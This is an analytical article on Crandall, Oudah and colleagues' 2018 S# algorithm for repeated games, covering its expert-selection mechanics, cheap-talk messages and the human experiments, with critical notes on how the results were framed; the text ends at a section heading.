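# "Cooperating with Machines" (2018) and the S# Algorithm

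## The problem: cooperating with a partner who wants something different

S# (pronounced "S sharp") is an algorithm for playing repeated games, in which the same players play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Its designers built it for two-player games in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. It can exchange short messages with its partner, who may be a person or another program. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues presented S# in *Cooperating with machines*, published in *Nature Communications* on 16 January 2018. Their main claim was that S# cooperates about as well as people do across a range of games, whether its partner is a person or another program, and that fairly simple mechanisms are enough for this.

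Jacob Crandall, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University in Utah, and Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab led the paper's team of ten authors. Three of the others were at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, where Crandall had earlier developed the algorithm that S# extends. The rest included a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine and a researcher at the Toulouse School of Economics. In a preprint circulated in March 2017, *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues called S# the first general-purpose algorithm able to learn to cooperate with people quickly in situations its designers had not anticipated, but they left that sentence out of the published abstract.

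Most of the famous successes of game-playing AI came in chess, poker and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Other research has produced robots and programs that work with people toward a shared goal. S# is designed for situations between these two, where both players can gain by cooperating but each can also gain at the other's expense.

### Three games and a definition of cooperation

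The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two players who both reason this way therefore get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

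Repeating the game can make defection unprofitable. A player who defects on a cooperating partner gains 2 points in that round. If the partner then responds by defecting, the player gets at most 1 point a round instead of 3, and after two such rounds has lost more than the original defection gained. The prospect of retaliation can therefore keep two entirely selfish players cooperating, provided that neither knows which round will be the last. Experimenters usually keep the length of the game secret for this reason.

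Cooperation looks different in other games. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study co-written by Crandall, lists the payoffs for two others that recur in the experiments on S#. (Its Prisoner's Dilemma is the one above with every payoff multiplied by 20.) In Chicken, each player either yields or insists. If both yield, each gets 84. If one insists and the other yields, the insisting player gets 100 and the yielding player gets 33. If both insist, both get nothing. Yielding is therefore the best reply to a partner who keeps insisting, which makes bullying profitable for anyone who can keep it up.

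In the Alternator Game, each player has three actions, called A, B and C here. The game is symmetric, so a table of one player's payoffs covers both players.

| Player's own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 35 | 100 |
| **B** | 70 | 10 | 45 |
| **C** | 40 | 30 | 40 |

In any single round, at least one player gets 40 or less. The players can do much better by taking turns. One plays A while the other plays C, and they swap in the next round, so each averages 70. But in every round, the player who plays C gets 40 and could have had 70 by playing B, which would have cut the partner's payoff from 100 to 35.

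Crandall and colleagues needed one definition of cooperation that would fit all of these, and they took it from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. It starts from the maximin value, the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that is 1, since a defector never gets less. In Chicken it is 33, which a yielding player gets even from a bully. The Nash bargaining solution is then the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. For the Prisoner's Dilemma:

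- both players cooperate every round: (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4
- the players take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 each: 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25
- both players defect every round: 0 × 0 = 0

So the solution is for both to cooperate. In Chicken, both yield, and in the Alternator Game, they take turns. The paper uses "mutual cooperation" to mean that both players play the Nash bargaining solution. This standard is strict, because a stable but lopsided arrangement doesn't count. Even so, the share of rounds in mutual cooperation correlated closely with a player's payoffs (0.909) in the last of the three studies with people.

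A player can know what the cooperative outcome is without knowing how to reach it. Repeated games like these can have infinitely many Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium both players always defect, while others split the gains evenly or favour one player. Two players may each follow a reasonable strategy and still fail to coordinate because they are aiming at different equilibria.

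People often deal with this by talking. Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send and do not bind the sender; Oudah and colleagues add that the receiver cannot verify them. In costly signalling, by contrast, the expense of the signal is the evidence. A ten-year warranty is a costly signal because offering one would ruin a manufacturer of shoddy goods. "I will cooperate if you do" is equally easy to say whether or not the speaker means it. Such a message can still help both players aim for the same arrangement out of the many available, and over repeated rounds the partner can check whether the speaker keeps promises. Everything S# sends is cheap talk. In its games, each player picks messages from a fixed list at the start of a round and sees the partner's messages only after sending its own.

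### What a successful algorithm would need

Crandall and colleagues set three requirements for the algorithm. First, it must do well across many kinds of games, including ones that nobody tuned it for. Second, it must adapt to different partners without knowing beforehand how they behave, discouraging those who would exploit it and winning over those who are merely distrustful. Third, it must learn quickly, because a person will not wait through thousands of rounds.

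The third requirement rules out many machine learning algorithms. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) say that experimenters can reasonably ask human participants to play at most 100 rounds. They tested eight learning algorithms in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each against a copy of itself. Five were still earning roughly what random play would earn well past round 100. Within 100 rounds, two settled on mutual defection and only one, S++, reached mutual cooperation.

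Speed is also hard to combine with flexibility. If the partner is also learning, what an algorithm learns about them in the first ten rounds may be false by the thirtieth, partly because of the algorithm's own actions.

### The contest of 25 algorithms

To find out whether any existing method met the requirements, Crandall and colleagues ran 25 algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning against one another. They took the games from the periodic table of 2×2 games, which lists every distinct structure possible when two players have two actions each and strictly rank the four outcomes. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 combinations. Swapping the labels on the rows or columns doesn't change the game, so dividing by the four possible labellings leaves 144. These include the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, but not the Alternator Game, which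 has three actions.

The algorithms played games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and the researchers ranked them on six metrics:

- average payoff across all games and all partners
- the share of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any of the others did
- its worst relative score
- its share of the population after 10,000 generations of simulated evolution, in which algorithms that earn more become more common
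- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament, which count as two metrics

Six metrics at three lengths give each algorithm 18 ranks. A selection:

| Algorithm | Mean rank | Best and worst rank | Rank by average payoff at 100 / 1,000 / 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1, 2 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Manipulator | 3.7 | 2, 8 | 3 / 2 / 3 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 1, 20 | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (generalised) | 15.3 | 8, 23 | 11 / 14 / 22 |
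| Exp3 | 17.2 | 6, 25 | 19 / 23 / 11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 17.6 | 9, 25 | 9 / 17 / 24 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 18.1 | 13, 23 | 14 / 19 / 23 |
| Random play | 24.4 | 23, 25 | 24 / 25 / 25 |

S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) introduced it as a way to choose among ready-made strategies according to the payoff each might achieve.

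Generous tit-for-tat's low ranking may be surprising, given its reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move, occasionally forgiving a defection. Crandall and colleagues report that it and its relatives succeed in Prisoner's Dilemmas. They are unreliable in the other games in the table, and become more so as games get longer because they do not adapt to the partner. This can happen in Chicken when the partner insists every round. Retaliating then earns nothing, while yielding earns 33, but a fixed rule of answering like with like keeps retaliating for as long as the game lasts.

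The regret-minimising algorithms, including Exp3 and GIGA-WoLF, failed for a different reason. Regret is the gap between what a player earned and what its best fixed option would have earned *if the partner had made exactly the same moves*. If two players cooperate for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they earn 30 points each. Constant defection would have earned 50 against the same ten cooperative moves, so the regret is 20 and the algorithm drifts towards defecting. But a partner playing tit-for-tat would have answered each defection with its own, so constant defection would have earned 5 points once and then 1 point nine times, 14 in all. In poker, where there is no cooperation to lose, minimising regret works very well and is a central part of the champion programs. Crandall had proposed replacing regret with a measure he called disappointment, which drops the assumption that the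 partner's moves would have stayed the same.

Crandall designed the winning algorithm, and his group also chose the field and wrote the implementations, which may have favoured it. The ranking also depends on which algorithms were entered, and a mean rank of 1.2 doesn't show the margin in points. Still, a sweep across six metrics and three game lengths would be hard to get by luck or by a favourable choice of measure. M-Qubed, a learning algorithm that Crandall had published earlier with Michael Goodrich, another of the paper's authors, also ranked far lower, with a mean rank of 13.2.

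In Chicken, S++ started with strategies that demand the larger share. This failed against a copy of itself, and both copies switched to fair strategies. Against Bully, which does not back down, S++ learned to yield. Against a weaker learning algorithm, it kept bullying because that worked.

### S++ meets people

In the first of their three studies with human participants, Crandall and colleagues had people play four repeated games of at least 50 rounds each with another person, with S++, or with MBRL-1, a more conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm. The players could not send messages. S++ had learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played with a person, the pair reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Two players choosing at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both cooperate in 25% of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently, and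 Crandall and colleagues wrote in the preprint that S++ cooperated with people as often as people cooperated with each other.

The first study in the 2018 paper is very probably an experiment that five of the same authors had already reported in 2014, with a much more triumphant conclusion. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 58 people on a university campus, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and paid them $5 to $15 according to their scores. Each played four games of 50 to 57 rounds against four unidentified partners: another person, S++, a model-based reinforcement learner, and a tit-for-tat-style program whose results the 2014 report omits. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, a variant of rock-paper-scissors named after Lloyd Shapley, and an irregular game called Chaos, which the researchers invented so that the right move would not be obvious. The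 identification rests on the design, since the number of games, their length and the three main kinds of player match the 2018 description. The main text of the 2018 paper does not cite the earlier report or give the number of participants in its first study.

In 2014 the authors concluded that human supremacy over machines in social games was "no longer a given" and that S++ had been more successful overall than people. In 2018 they used the study to show that S++ falls short with people. If the two papers do describe one experiment, these conclusions are compatible because they rest on different measures. The 2014 paper compared average payoffs for each pairing. S++ and people earned about the same with human partners, but S++ came out ahead overall because it earned more than people did when the partner was S++ or the reinforcement learner. Two copies of S++ also outscored two people in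 every game but Chicken, where the copies spent the opening rounds trying to bully each other and sometimes needed more than 50 rounds to reach the cooperative solution. The 2018 paper measured how often a pair reached the Nash bargaining solution, and both S++ and people did poorly on that measure with human partners.

The 2014 headline therefore depends largely on how well S++ does with other software. The 2018 framing is more useful for anyone who wants a machine to cooperate with people, though it also needs care. S++ did no worse with people than people did with each other, so the result is hard to attribute to a failing specific to machines. Neither kind of player could talk to its partner, and Crandall and colleagues suspected that this held them back.

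## How S# chooses a strategy and what to say

S++ learns quickly because it does not have to invent a strategy during the game. It works out a set of complete strategies beforehand, called experts, and then only has to find one that suits the partner. S# follows the same procedure with two additions: the partner's proposals narrow the choice of expert, and the chosen expert produces messages. The procedure has six steps:

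1. Before the game, compute the experts from the game's rules and payoffs.
2. Keep the experts that could earn at least the aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round that the algorithm currently believes it can achieve.
3. Of these, keep the ones that fit the partner's latest proposal. If none fit, ignore the proposal.
4. Pick one expert.
5. Follow it for a few rounds.
6. Adjust the aspiration level to the payoffs received, and go back to step 2.

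### Building the experts

S# starts by looking for compromises. It gives its own payoff a weight ω between 0 and 1 and the partner's payoff the remaining weight, so that a pair of moves *a* in situation *s* scores

y(s, a) = ω × (S#'s payoff) + (1 − ω) × (partner's payoff)

It then finds the joint plan with the highest score. If each round is a single simultaneous choice, that is just the best-scoring pair of moves. In a repeated stochastic game, where a round can be a sequence of moves, an early move also affects what is possible later in the round. The value of a pair of moves is then

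Q(s, a) = y(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the moves lead to situation s′, V(s′) is the highest Q available there, and the sum runs over all the situations that could come next.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, suppose S# gives its own payoff a weight of 0.1 and its partner's a weight of 0.9. Letting the partner exploit S# scores 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while mutual cooperation scores 3. If S# weights its own payoff at 0.5, mutual cooperation still scores 3, but exploitation in either direction scores only 2.5. At 0.9, the plan with the highest score is for S# to exploit the partner. S# also adds plans that alternate between two of these outcomes from round to round. It does not use longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to recognise.

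The version that played with people kept five compromises from each game's list. One is the fairest. Two others give each player in turn as much as possible while leaving the other at least its maximin value, which is 1 here. The last two are those whose payoffs differ most from the rest. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, these rules give the following selection:

| Joint plan | S#'s average | Partner's average | Kept? |
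|---|---|---|---|
| S# always exploits the partner | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Alternate between S# exploiting and both cooperating | 4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Take turns exploiting each other | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Alternate between the partner exploiting and both cooperating | 1.5 | 4 | Yes |
| The partner always exploits S# | 0 | 5 | Yes |

S# turns each compromise into two experts. One is a follower, which plays S#'s part of the plan and never punishes. The other is a trigger strategy, which plays the same part but, if the partner departs from the plan, switches to whatever strategy holds the partner's payoff lowest. It punishes until the partner has earned less in total than sticking to the plan would have earned.

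If a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects and keeps defecting while S# punishes it, one round of punishment only cancels its gain. The partner has 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as for two rounds of cooperation. After a second round of punishment it has 7 points, compared with 9 for three rounds of cooperation, and S# returns to its offer. If the partner cooperates during the punishment, it gets 0 for that round, and one round is enough. Crandall's 2014 version keeps count with a "guilt" score and adds a small amount for the first offence so that the partner cannot merely break even.

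In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that always defects gets at least 1 point a round, whatever the punishment, so a trigger strategy cannot make a self-interested partner accept the plan that gives it no points.

Three more experts bring the total to 13. One plays the maximin strategy, and another is a "preventative" strategy from Crandall's later work on stochastic games. The third is MBRL-1, a reinforcement learner that models the partner's behaviour and plays the best reply to it. MBRL-1 was also a separate opponent in the first study with people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the 13 experts cover several well-known strategies. The follower for mutual cooperation always cooperates, one of the trigger strategies is generous tit-for-tat, and MBRL-1 soon learns to defect every round against a partner who always cooperates.

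All of this assumes that S# knows its partner's payoffs, which is often unrealistic. Crandall tested S++ in 50 randomly generated games, adding random errors to each player's information about the other's payoffs. Bully and Manipulator, which each commit to a single precomputed target, performed much worse with the errors. S++ performed only slightly worse, because it had many experts to choose from and could abandon one that relied on a bad estimate.

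### Choosing among them

An expert's potential, written ρ, is the highest payoff per round that the algorithm could expect from it. The maximin expert's potential is the maximin value, for example, and a trigger strategy's potential in the 2014 version is what it earns when the partner gives the best reply. With the aspiration level written as α, the eligible experts at round *t* are

E(t) = {e : ρₑ(t) ≥ α(t)}

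In the 2014 version, α starts at the highest potential of any expert, so only experts with that potential are eligible at first. The others become eligible when poor payoffs lower α.

The "++" stands for this filter. Crandall added it to four existing methods of choosing experts, including Exp3 and an older algorithm called S, and ran each method with and without it against twelve partner algorithms in ten games. After 1,000 rounds, all four enhanced methods had an average disappointment below 0.05 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, well below the originals. They were still earning more than the originals after 50,000 rounds. Crandall's explanation is that a short list of experts makes an algorithm predictable enough for its partner to adapt to, whereas an algorithm trying out all its experts changes behaviour too often.

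This optimism is a drawback against Bully. The right response is often to give in, but giving in has a low potential, so α must fall a long way before a submissive expert becomes eligible. For this reason, one of the enhanced methods did worse than its original against Bully for the first 100 rounds. The 2014 version also had a safety rule that switched to the maximin strategy if total payoffs fell too far below the guaranteed minimum. But the permitted shortfall was 100 points and the maximum payoff per round was 1, so the rule could never take effect in a 50-round game.

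S# then applies the filter that S++ lacks. Let E_cong(t) be the experts whose plan matches the partner's last proposal. The eligible set becomes

E(t) = {e in E_cong(t) : ρₑ(t) ≥ α(t)}

If this set is empty, S# goes back to the larger set. A proposal can therefore affect which option S# chooses from those that meet its aspiration level, but it cannot make S# choose an option below that level.

To pick from the eligible experts, S# uses the rule of algorithm S. The rule is a form of satisficing, which means settling for something good enough instead of searching for the best. If the current expert earned an average of R per round over the last *m* rounds, the probability of keeping it is

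min(1, (R / α)^m)

Otherwise S# draws an expert at random from the eligible set. It always keeps an expert that meets the aspiration level, probably keeps one that falls slightly short, and probably drops one that falls far short. In the 2014 version, *m* varies because a spell with one expert ends as soon as a pair of moves recurs, usually within four rounds if each player has two actions.

After each spell, and before deciding whether to keep the expert, S# updates its aspiration level:

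α(t + m) = λ^m α(t) + (1 − λ^m) R

The new level is a weighted average of the old one and the recent payoffs. The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer λ is to 1, the more slowly α changes.

### A worked example

Suppose S# is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and α is currently 3. Let λ be 0.9 and *m* be 3, values chosen here to keep the arithmetic short. For simplicity, take the potential of each compromise to be S#'s payoff when both players stick to it, and ignore MBRL-1, whose potential depends on the partner's record.

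The compromises worth 3, 4 and 5 to S# pass the aspiration test, and those worth 0 and 1.5 fail. The partner now proposes that both cooperate. That leaves two experts: the trigger strategy and the follower for mutual cooperation. Suppose S# picks the trigger strategy.

If the partner keeps its word, S# earns 3 a round, α stays at 3, and S# keeps the same expert with probability 1. It therefore continues to cooperate unless the partner changes its behavior.

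Now suppose instead that the partner breaks its word and S# averages only 1 per round over the three rounds. Since 0.9³ is 0.729, the new aspiration level is

0.729 × 3 + 0.271 × 1 ≈ 2.46

The probability of keeping the expert is (1 / 2.46)³, or about 7%, so S# will almost certainly draw again. But the drop in α has not made any new compromise eligible, since the next one down is worth 1.5. If S# keeps earning 1 per round, α falls to 2.06, 1.77, 1.56 and then 1.41. The plan that gives the partner 4 and S# 1.5 becomes eligible only after this fifth update, 15 rounds after the trouble began.

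S# can therefore drop an expert within a few rounds but takes much longer to lower its demands. How fast they fall depends on λ. Crandall used 0.99 in 2014, and with that value the same fall would take 138 rounds, far more than the 50 or so that people played in the first study.

### Turning events into messages

Most learning algorithms give a machine little to talk about. Many store what they learn as numbers, such as estimates of how much each move is worth in each situation. In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (2015), Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues were the first to add cheap talk to a version of S++. They expected talk about such estimates to be too low-level to mean much to a person whose interests conflict with the machine's. An S++ expert is easier to put into words because it contains a plan, a degree of fairness, an expectation of what the partner will do and, in a trigger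 strategy, a penalty.

S# builds a finite-state machine for each expert, which is a set of states with rules for which event leads from one state to another. In the type that S# uses, a transition can also produce a message from a fixed list of 19 speech acts. The events are general: the payoff was satisfactory, the partner broke the agreement, the partner gained by breaking it, or the punishment is over. The same state machines work in every game because none of these events depends on a particular game's details.

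Proposals are the exception, since they have to describe a plan. In a simple game, S# names the moves. In a game with many moves per round, a full description would be too long for normal conversation, so S# uses phrases such as "Let's cooperate" or "I get the higher payoff" and leaves the partner to work out the rest. This is possible because the possible compromises are much the same from game to game. Crandall and colleagues compare the Prisoner's Dilemma with a simulation in which two players share the energy resources of a small power grid. Their rules have almost nothing in common, but both games offer a range of deals from lopsided to fair.

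When S# uses the trigger strategy for mutual cooperation, it first proposes a plan ("Let's always play", followed by the pair of moves) and adds a threat, "u will get punished if u don't follow this plan." These messages come from a deliberately unemotional version of S# that Oudah and colleagues wrote for their 2018 study. While the partner cooperates, the original S# sends praise.

When the partner then defects, the state machine registers a broken expectation and S# sends "that was not what I expected". The machine also checks whether the partner gained from defecting. The partner got 5 instead of 3, so the machine moves to its punishment state and S# sends "I will punish u for this." S# defects until the partner's gain is gone, which takes two rounds if the partner keeps defecting. The unemotional version reports this with "I punished u", whereas the original version's messages express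 pleasure at the partner's losses. Finally, the machine moves to a forgiveness state, and S# sends "I am done punishing u" and renews its original proposal.

The messages match S#'s behaviour because both come from the same expert. Crandall and colleagues describe the messages in the preprint as the algorithm's "stream of consciousness". When S# threatens to punish, the rule that will carry out the punishment is already in place. The messages are still cheap talk, because S# can drop the expert and its promises at the end of a spell.

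Being open about its plans also makes S# easier to exploit, because a partner can take advantage of knowing what it will do next. S# therefore stops talking when the partner repeatedly ignores its proposals. Crandall and colleagues add that people use the silent treatment to punish and show displeasure, which is a second reason for S# to stop talking.

Trusting the partner's messages is also risky. In the worked example, the partner could propose cooperation every round and then defect. As long as α was no higher than 3, S# would accept and keep drawing from the same two experts. If it drew the follower, it would cooperate and get nothing. To prevent this, S# considers the partner's proposals less often the more the partner fails to act on them.

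### Why S++ starts by bullying

The same rules explain how S++ behaved in Chicken, where yielding together gives each player 84 and successful bullying gives the bully 100. The aspiration level α starts at the highest potential, so S++ begins with experts that aim for 100. When S++ plays a copy of itself, both try to bully and both get nothing. If this happened every round with λ at 0.99, α would take 18 rounds to fall from 100 to 84 and make the fair outcome eligible. Once both copies settle on yielding, each earns 84, which meets its aspiration level, so the arrangement is stable. This slow decline fits what Crandall and colleagues saw when they paired S++ with itself, as early attempts to bully gave way to fair play.

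Against a partner who gives in, the same procedure makes S++ keep bullying. S++ gets a payoff of 100, so α stays high and S++ is certain to keep the bullying expert. The fair outcome never becomes eligible because its payoff is only 84. In the tests by Crandall and colleagues, the weaker learner that S++ kept bullying was MBRL-2, another reinforcement learner. Algorithm S, which chooses experts in the same way but without the aspiration filter, did not learn to bully MBRL-2 consistently. The filter makes S++ persistent enough to teach a weaker partner to submit, and the researchers count this among its strengths because it raises S++'s payoffs.

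S# therefore cooperates only as a means to its own payoff. It considers the partner's payoff when it draws up the compromises and when a trigger strategy calculates how long to punish, but it chooses among experts based only on what it can earn itself. Talking does not change this. If a partner in Chicken who keeps giving in proposed that both yield while α was 100, no expert with that plan would be eligible, so S# would discard the proposal and keep insisting that the partner yield.

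## The experiments with people

The evidence for S# as a partner for people comes from three studies, in which 220 people played 472 repeated games. The first study used S++ and allowed no messages. The second used games with several moves per round and S#-, an early version of S# that sends messages but does not respond to its partner's. Crandall and colleagues base their main conclusions on the third study, which used the full S#.

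### The final study

Sixty-six volunteers played Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma through a computer interface that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. Depending on the condition, either both players could send messages or neither could. People had to pick their messages from the 19 speech acts available to S#. Without messages, S# reduces to S++.

Without messages, neither two people nor a person and S# cooperated often. With messages, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated doubled for both kinds of pair. Both kinds also took fewer rounds to cooperate twice in a row. S# both sends messages and acts on its partner's proposals, and this comparison turns on both abilities together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

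Two copies of S# did better still. Without messages, they reached mutual cooperation as often as human pairs and mixed pairs did with messages. When the copies could talk to each other, they cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a person. BYU News, the news service of Crandall's university, wrote that machine cooperation was "at times even more effective than among humans". This is true of two machines playing each other, but a person playing with S# did about as well as a person playing with another person.

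### What the players sent and what they thought of each other

Crandall and colleagues sorted the listed messages into five categories and found that S# sent significantly more "Hate" and "Threats" than people did, while people sent more praise. The threats follow from the design, since S# uses trigger strategies and announces their punishments in advance. The hostility came from the choice of wording, and the script that Oudah and colleagues wrote for the 2015 version included "You buffoon!" and "Serves you right, jerk."

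This did not noticeably hurt the partners' opinion of S#. After games with messages, participants rated their partner's intelligence, the clarity of its intentions and the usefulness of the communication, each on a five-point scale. Crandall and colleagues found no significant difference between S# and human partners in these ratings or in how often participants judged them to be human.

Finding no significant difference does not show that two things are equal. Suppose 36 participants judge a human partner, another 36 judge S#, and about half of each group guess "human". (The researchers used 36 pairings of each kind to compare how quickly people began to cooperate.) The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −23 to +23 percentage points, so people could be much better than S# at passing for human without the study detecting it. To support a claim of equality, the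 researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and then show that the real gap was smaller. The main text reports no such test.

In an experiment without messages, reported in 2015, Oudah and colleagues asked participants whether they thought their partner was a person or a robot, and how confident they were. People scored as more human than S++, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.078). The fixed list of messages in the final study would have made S# harder to spot, because people limited to a program's phrases have few ways to sound human.

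### Games with several moves per round

The second study tested whether the approach works when a plan is too long to state in full. Its main example is the Block Game, in which two players take turns picking from nine numbered blocks until each has three. A set is valid if all its blocks share a colour, all share a shape, or no two blocks share a colour or a shape. A valid set scores the sum of its numbers, and an invalid set scores minus a quarter of that sum.

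If both players take a mixed set, each gets 18 points. If one takes all the squares and leaves the triangles, the payoffs are 40 and 10. If they take turns with the squares, they average 25 points each, which is the Nash bargaining solution. This requires one player to accept 10 points first and trust the other to do the same next. A player can also prevent this outcome by taking a single block that the other needs.

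The study is very probably the one that Oudah and colleagues published in 2015. That study had 96 participants, and adding the 58 in the first study and the 66 in the last gives exactly 220. The 2015 study also used a second game, a maze in which two players try to swap corners. The shortest route goes through a gate that admits only one of them. If both choose a slightly longer route, each gets 16 points. If only one takes the short route, that player gets 22 and the other gets 0. If both try it, they get 7 each. The maze is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma spread over many moves.

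Each participant played 54 rounds of the maze and 51 of the Block Game with the same type of partner. Oudah and colleagues recorded the outcome each pair reached by round 50. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 12, that reached the most cooperative outcome. The counts include halves, presumably for pairs that split their play between two outcomes.

| Partner of the human player | Maze: 16 points each | Block Game: turns with the squares |
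|---|---|---|
| Another person, silent | 3 | 2 |
| Another person, talking freely | 12 | 7 |
| S++, silent | 5 | 1.5 |
| S#-, commenting on past rounds only | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| S#-, commenting and announcing plans | 9.5 | 9 |

In the last ten rounds, S#- earned significantly more than silent S++ when it sent both comments and plans (p = 0.003), but not when it sent only comments (p = 0.234). Participants also rated the robot as more intelligent when it announced plans, but not when it only commented. Unlike praise or insults, a proposal gives the two players one arrangement to aim for. The experiment did not include plans without comments, so the comments may still have helped.

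The comparison between silent and talking partners is harder to interpret than in the final study. Participants in the silent conditions did not know who their partner was. In the talking conditions, they either talked with another person or heard the messages from a small Nao robot that sat in front of them. People's reluctance to cooperate with a machine may therefore have partly offset the gain from messages.

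The 2017 preprint was inconsistent about which algorithm people had played with in these more complex games. In the main text, Crandall and colleagues wrote that S# formed effective relationships with people, but in the chart caption they named S#-. In the published version, they name S#- throughout the result and add that its inability to respond to its partner limited it. They still say that they studied partnerships between people and S# in five games, but they appear to be counting the maze and the Block Game, and people had played the full S# in only three games.

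In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020), Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, again including Crandall, tested the full S# in the Block Game. Forty-five people each played 15 rounds with a robot arm that had a screen for a face. The robot always took account of the person's proposals, but it announced its own plans only in some conditions. When it gave no signals, the pair cooperated in only about 25% of rounds. The rate was more than twice as high in every other condition, including one in which the robot showed emotions and awareness of its surroundings but did not announce plans. People earned an average of $0.76 a round when the robot announced its plans and $0.46 when it did not. The robot's average earnings also rose with announced plans, from $0.76 to $1.04.

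Whiting and colleagues used a looser measure of cooperation than the 2018 paper. They counted rounds in which both players took safe, fair sets as well as rounds in which the players took turns with the squares. None of the ten silent human pairs in their study took turns with the squares, so they would have scored zero for mutual cooperation under the 2018 definition, even though most of their rounds were fair and profitable.

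S# does not consider that safe arrangement early in the game because the payoff is below its aspiration level. Instead, it tries to take turns or to keep the squares for itself. Its human partners often preferred the safe sets, and in many rounds the two players fought and both lost money. To check whether people were just reacting to a robot, Whiting and colleagues had a human assistant secretly play the moves that S# selected. The ten participants in this version believed they were playing a person, but fought about as much as those facing the robot and earned only about half of what people earned with a real human partner.

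In the Block Game, S# without messages was a worse partner than a silent person. The strict 2018 measure would not have shown this, because it does not count fair arrangements that fall short of the best one. Announcing plans largely fixed the problem, though the benefits were uneven. Over all conditions, the robot earned $0.90 a round and its partners earned $0.61. The robot proposed keeping the squares permanently in 12 of the 22 games with announced plans, and people did so in four.

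### Why S# cooperated more reliably than people

Crandall and colleagues attribute the success of S# to its messages, its varied set of experts and its rule for choosing among them. In the experiments with people, they varied only the messages. Their evidence for the experts and the selection rule comes mostly from the contest of 25 algorithms, which included three selection rules, each tested with both the full set of experts and a simpler set.

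| Selection rule | Full set of experts | Simple experts |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| EEE, which sometimes tries an expert at random | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Exp3, which minimises regret | 17.2 | 20.9 |

Richer experts improved the rank under every rule, but the rule seems to matter more, since S++ with simple experts outranked EEE with the full set. These results come from play against other programs, and nobody has shown that the same ordering holds with human partners.

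The researchers observed that people and S# differed in loyalty, by which they mean sticking with cooperation once it is under way. They checked whether either player in a pair that had cooperated for two rounds in a row later stopped cooperating. S# typically did not, because its selection rule keeps any expert that earns at least the aspiration level. Many people did, and almost all of them earned less as a result. A sizeable share of participants also failed to do what they had said they would, whereas S# usually carried out its proposals.

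Crandall and colleagues then estimated that human pairs could have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S# if everyone had been loyal and had kept their verbal commitments.

Part of this result is true by definition, because cooperation that neither player ever abandons lasts until the end of the game. A pair that first cooperates in rounds 9 and 10 of a 50-round game would be credited with 42 cooperative rounds, even if the arrangement actually collapsed in round 11. But the result also implies that human pairs must have reached cooperation, or at least promised it, fairly early, and that they had much more trouble keeping to an arrangement than finding one.

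The estimate also assumes that all other behaviour would have stayed the same, which is hard to believe. People who had to keep every promise might promise less or hold out for a better deal, which would make the estimate too high. But they might also trust their partners sooner after seeing them keep their word, which would make it too low. And since the calculation changes both players at once, it doesn't show what one honest person would gain with an ordinary partner. The 2018 paper is more careful than the 2017 preprint. It changes the claim that human pairs "would have" performed nearly as well to "could have" and states the assumption.

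*Learn to Collaborate with Humans* (Chenlinangjia, 2015), a master's thesis that Crandall supervised, reports a pattern that fits the explanation. Its experiment with 66 people is very probably the final study. The highest scorers opened with fair proposals and kept to them, while low scorers failed to carry out the proposals they made. But defection by their partners could have both lowered their scores and given them good reason to abandon their proposals.

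Conversations from the Block Game show how people can repair a broken agreement. In one pair that Whiting and colleagues allowed to talk freely, the players worked out that taking turns was best, but the first player kept taking the squares for three more rounds. The second wondered aloud whether retaliation would be a good strategy, then ruined the next round for both of them. In the round after that, the first player let the second have the squares, and they took turns for the rest of the game. This is close to what S# does with a trigger strategy. Another pair agreed before the first round to alternate between the red and blue blocks, without checking the sums. Both players were honest and loyal, and they stuck to this less profitable plan throughout.

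### How far the 2018 results reach

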